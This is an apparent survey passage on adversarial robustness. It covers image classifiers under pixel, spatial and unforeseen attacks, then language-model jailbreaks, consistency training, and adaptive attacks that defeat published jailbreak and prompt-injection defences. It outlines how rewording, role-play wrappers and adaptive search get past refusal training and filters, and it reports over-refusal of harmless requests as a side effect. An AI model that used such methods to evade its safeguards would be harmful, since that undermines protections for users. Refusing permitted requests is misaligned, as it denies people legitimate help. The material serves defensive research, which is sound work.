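On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between such a pixel change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a small shift, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training against both families raised it to 65.7%. That is about five points below the most one could hope for, which was the first network's 71.0% on pixel changes, the harder of the two attacks.

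MNIST was harder, and networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together reached only about 50% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three. This was partly because gradient masking made the networks look robust to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks during training.

#### Why the families conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on some data, a model must give up robustness to one family of attacks to gain robustness to another. Their data resemble the constructed example of Kamath and colleagues, with one reliable coordinate and many weak ones. A tiny ℓ∞ change can reverse the averages of the weak coordinates. By contrast, an ℓ1 attacker whose changes may add up to 2 can turn the reliable coordinate from $+1$ to $-1$ but can shift the sum of the weak ones by at most 2. That sum averages about 111 if there are 3,072 weak coordinates and each averages 0.036.

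A classifier that uses the reliable coordinate resists the ℓ∞ attacker, and one that uses the weak coordinates resists the ℓ1 attacker. No classifier can be right more than half the time, averaged over the two attacks. A similar result holds for ℓ∞ changes and rotations, because a rotation can move the reliable coordinate away from the position the classifier uses. These data are much simpler than photographs, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the conflict is milder for photographs.

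#### Combining two attacks

An attacker can also apply two kinds of change to the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker that splits its allowance between them, for example by using half the range of rotations and half the pixel limit. This reduced the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on different mixtures of attacks and let the attacker use the full allowance for both kinds of change.

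| Attacks used in training | Pixel changes | Rotations and shifts | Attacker picks one | Attacker uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both applied together | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of pixel, spatial or combined | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

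Training on the worse of the two attacks protected well against each one alone but little against the combination. Surprisingly, training only on combined attacks did not work well even against combined attacks. Training on a mix of all three kinds did much better, though it scored 3.5 points lower against pixel changes than the specialised network. The test attack set the rotation first and then the pixel change, so searching over both together might lower the scores in the last column further.

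Rowe and colleagues also prove that, on data much like Tramèr and Boneh's, no linear classifier can do better than chance against the combined attack, although a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy when there is no attack. This limit may not apply to deeper networks.

### Attacks from families left out of training

An attacker may use a kind of change that the defender did not consider. Daniel Kang's team tested this on ImageNet in 2019 with different pixel limits. According to Tramèr and Boneh's summary, the team found that networks trained on one type of perturbation were not robust to the others. Kang then worked on a broader benchmark, which was later extended to newer models. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) describes this benchmark, which does not allow defenders to train on its attacks.

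Its eight main attacks include warping the image, covering it with snowflakes and overlaying a wood-grain pattern. Each is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that builds the altered image from the original $x$ and adjustable numbers $\delta$, such as the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches for the most damaging $\delta$ within a limit. The score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks. The table compares versions of ResNet-50.

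| Training | Unaltered images | Average under eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 1.0% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 1.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 6.0% |
| MoEx (mixes the statistics of images' internal features) | 79.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 limit 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error on random corruptions in the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, but it hardly helped against these attacks. CutMix and MoEx did better without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. CutMix raised accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9% under warping, but only from 0.0% to 0.2% under an attack on the image's JPEG encoding.

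Adversarial training on pixel changes gave the largest gains in the table, so it also protects against attacks outside the family it trains on, though unevenly. With ℓ2 training, accuracy was 39.7% under the JPEG attack but only 0.3% under an attack that overlays coloured shapes.

Other methods gave more protection against new attacks. Perceptual adversarial training limits the training attack by an estimate of how different the altered image looks from the original to a person, which allows many kinds of change at once. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best pixel-based training. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised this to 29.5%. Large-scale pre-training also helped. A large DINOv2 model scored 27.7% on the full benchmark without any adversarial training, about the same as the best adversarially trained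 transformer listed (25.8%). Even so, the models still fail under most of the attacks.

#### Changes made by an image generator

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, searched for attacks instead of writing each one by hand. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and looked for small changes to its internal activity that made a classifier give the picture a chosen wrong label. Changes to BigGAN's early layers alter coarse properties such as an object's shape, and those to its late layers alter fine texture. A person who did not know the purpose of the study checked that each picture still showed the original class. The table gives the average size of change needed to produce the wrong label, so higher numbers mean a more robust classifier.

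| Classifier | Early layers (coarse) | Middle layers | Late layers (fine) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Dunn and colleagues call pixel-based adversarial training "counterproductive", but their results support this only for coarse changes. To fool the adversarially trained network, an attacker limited to coarse changes needed a change about a third as large as for the ordinary ResNet-50, while an attacker who could use every layer needed one more than eight times as large. The adversarially trained network is probably more vulnerable to coarse changes because it relies more on shape, and some of what it learns about shape is also unreliable. EfficientNet-B4,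 a more accurate network, did as well overall without adversarial training and kept its resistance to coarse changes.

### Rewording a request to a language model

For a language model, the counterpart of rotating a photograph is rewording a request without changing its substance, for example by paraphrasing it, translating it or changing its tense. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the response should not depend on the wording. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

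Developers can add reworded or disguised versions of a harmful request to safety training and train the model to refuse them all, much as image training uses rotated copies of a picture. They can also augment the responses. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi's team proposed inserting refusals partway through harmful answers, so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply.

Some of this learning carries over to new wordings. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) reports that refusal training generalises well across languages and to some encodings, but poorly across tenses. It suggests this is because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, whereas a change of tense has to change the representation. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples fixed the problem, as training on a known kind of change usually does. An image network trained on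 flips can likewise remain sensitive to rotation. In both cases, how similar two changes seem to people is a poor guide to whether training on one will protect against the other.

#### Consistency training

Ordinary safety training needs a written target response for every prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, let the model supply its own. They paired each plain prompt with a "wrapped" version containing irrelevant text, such as a role-playing instruction, and recorded the model's response $y$ to the plain prompt. They then trained the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt by minimising

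$$-\log P_\theta\big(y \mid \text{wrapped prompt}\big).$$

This method resembles the penalty that Yang and colleagues used to make an image network's predictions agree on rotated copies. It works only if the model responds well to the plain prompt, since otherwise training would make the model consistently wrong. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

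The method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The test included both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones, so the 2.9% is an overall result that doesn't show how much of the protection extended to new jailbreaks.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Across two test sets, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded against the trained model, and it answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A second version of the method trained the model's internal activity, instead of its responses, to match on the two prompts. The model trained this way answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but 38.1% of the jailbreaks succeeded. The harmless sets contained only 191 requests in total. These requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong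 refusals. Some of the wrong refusals may be a form of excessive invariance, in which a model ignores wording that changes a request's meaning.

The study also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who prefers a wrong answer. In a small model, Gemma 2 2B, training fell short of complete consistency. The untrained model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers copied in the internal activity from the plain prompt, but only to 64% when they trained the model to reproduce that activity by itself.

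Consistency training uses fresh responses but computes its wrapped prompts only once, against the model as it was before training. In that respect, it is closer to training on stored adversarial examples than to adversarial training.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

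The original evaluations had mostly reused fixed lists of attacks or run general-purpose attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. An automated attacker proposed a prompt, then used feedback on how well it had worked to improve the next one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

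Three of the defences trained the model on examples of attacks:

- **MetaSecAlign**, a defence against prompt injection, had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark. An adaptive search raised it to 96%.
- **StruQ**, also for prompt injection, failed in every case tested.
- **Circuit Breakers**, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content, failed against 100% of adaptive jailbreaks on a standard test set.

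The MetaSecAlign result shows the stored-example problem in a language model, which appears almost perfectly safe against the old attacks but almost defenceless against new ones.

Defences that did not retrain the model did little better. Carefully designed instructions kept the attack success rate as low as 1% on the fixed benchmark, but adaptive attacks raised it above 95%. Separate filters that screen prompts for attacks also failed, though one, PIGuard, limited the success rate to 71%. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants together succeeded every time, so a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against people.

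These tests did not tightly limit the attacker's computing power, and they measured whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it took. A filter that stops casual attackers can still be useful, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

#### Protection that reached unseen attacks

The best evidence that a defence can generalise beyond its training examples comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026). This method selects a few of a language model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and adjusts how strongly they act. In one experiment, the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks. It still rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, including human-written jailbreaks and text found by automated search.

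| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Wrong refusals on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Automated attacks only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

The first and last rows are nearly equal, whereas the first should be far worse if training only removed the cases it had seen. This suggests that the method responds to something that harmful requests share however they are disguised. An attacker who knows the defence could still look for requests that lack this feature. Circuit Breakers, which also acts on a model's internal activity instead of memorising particular prompts, failed once attackers adapted to it.
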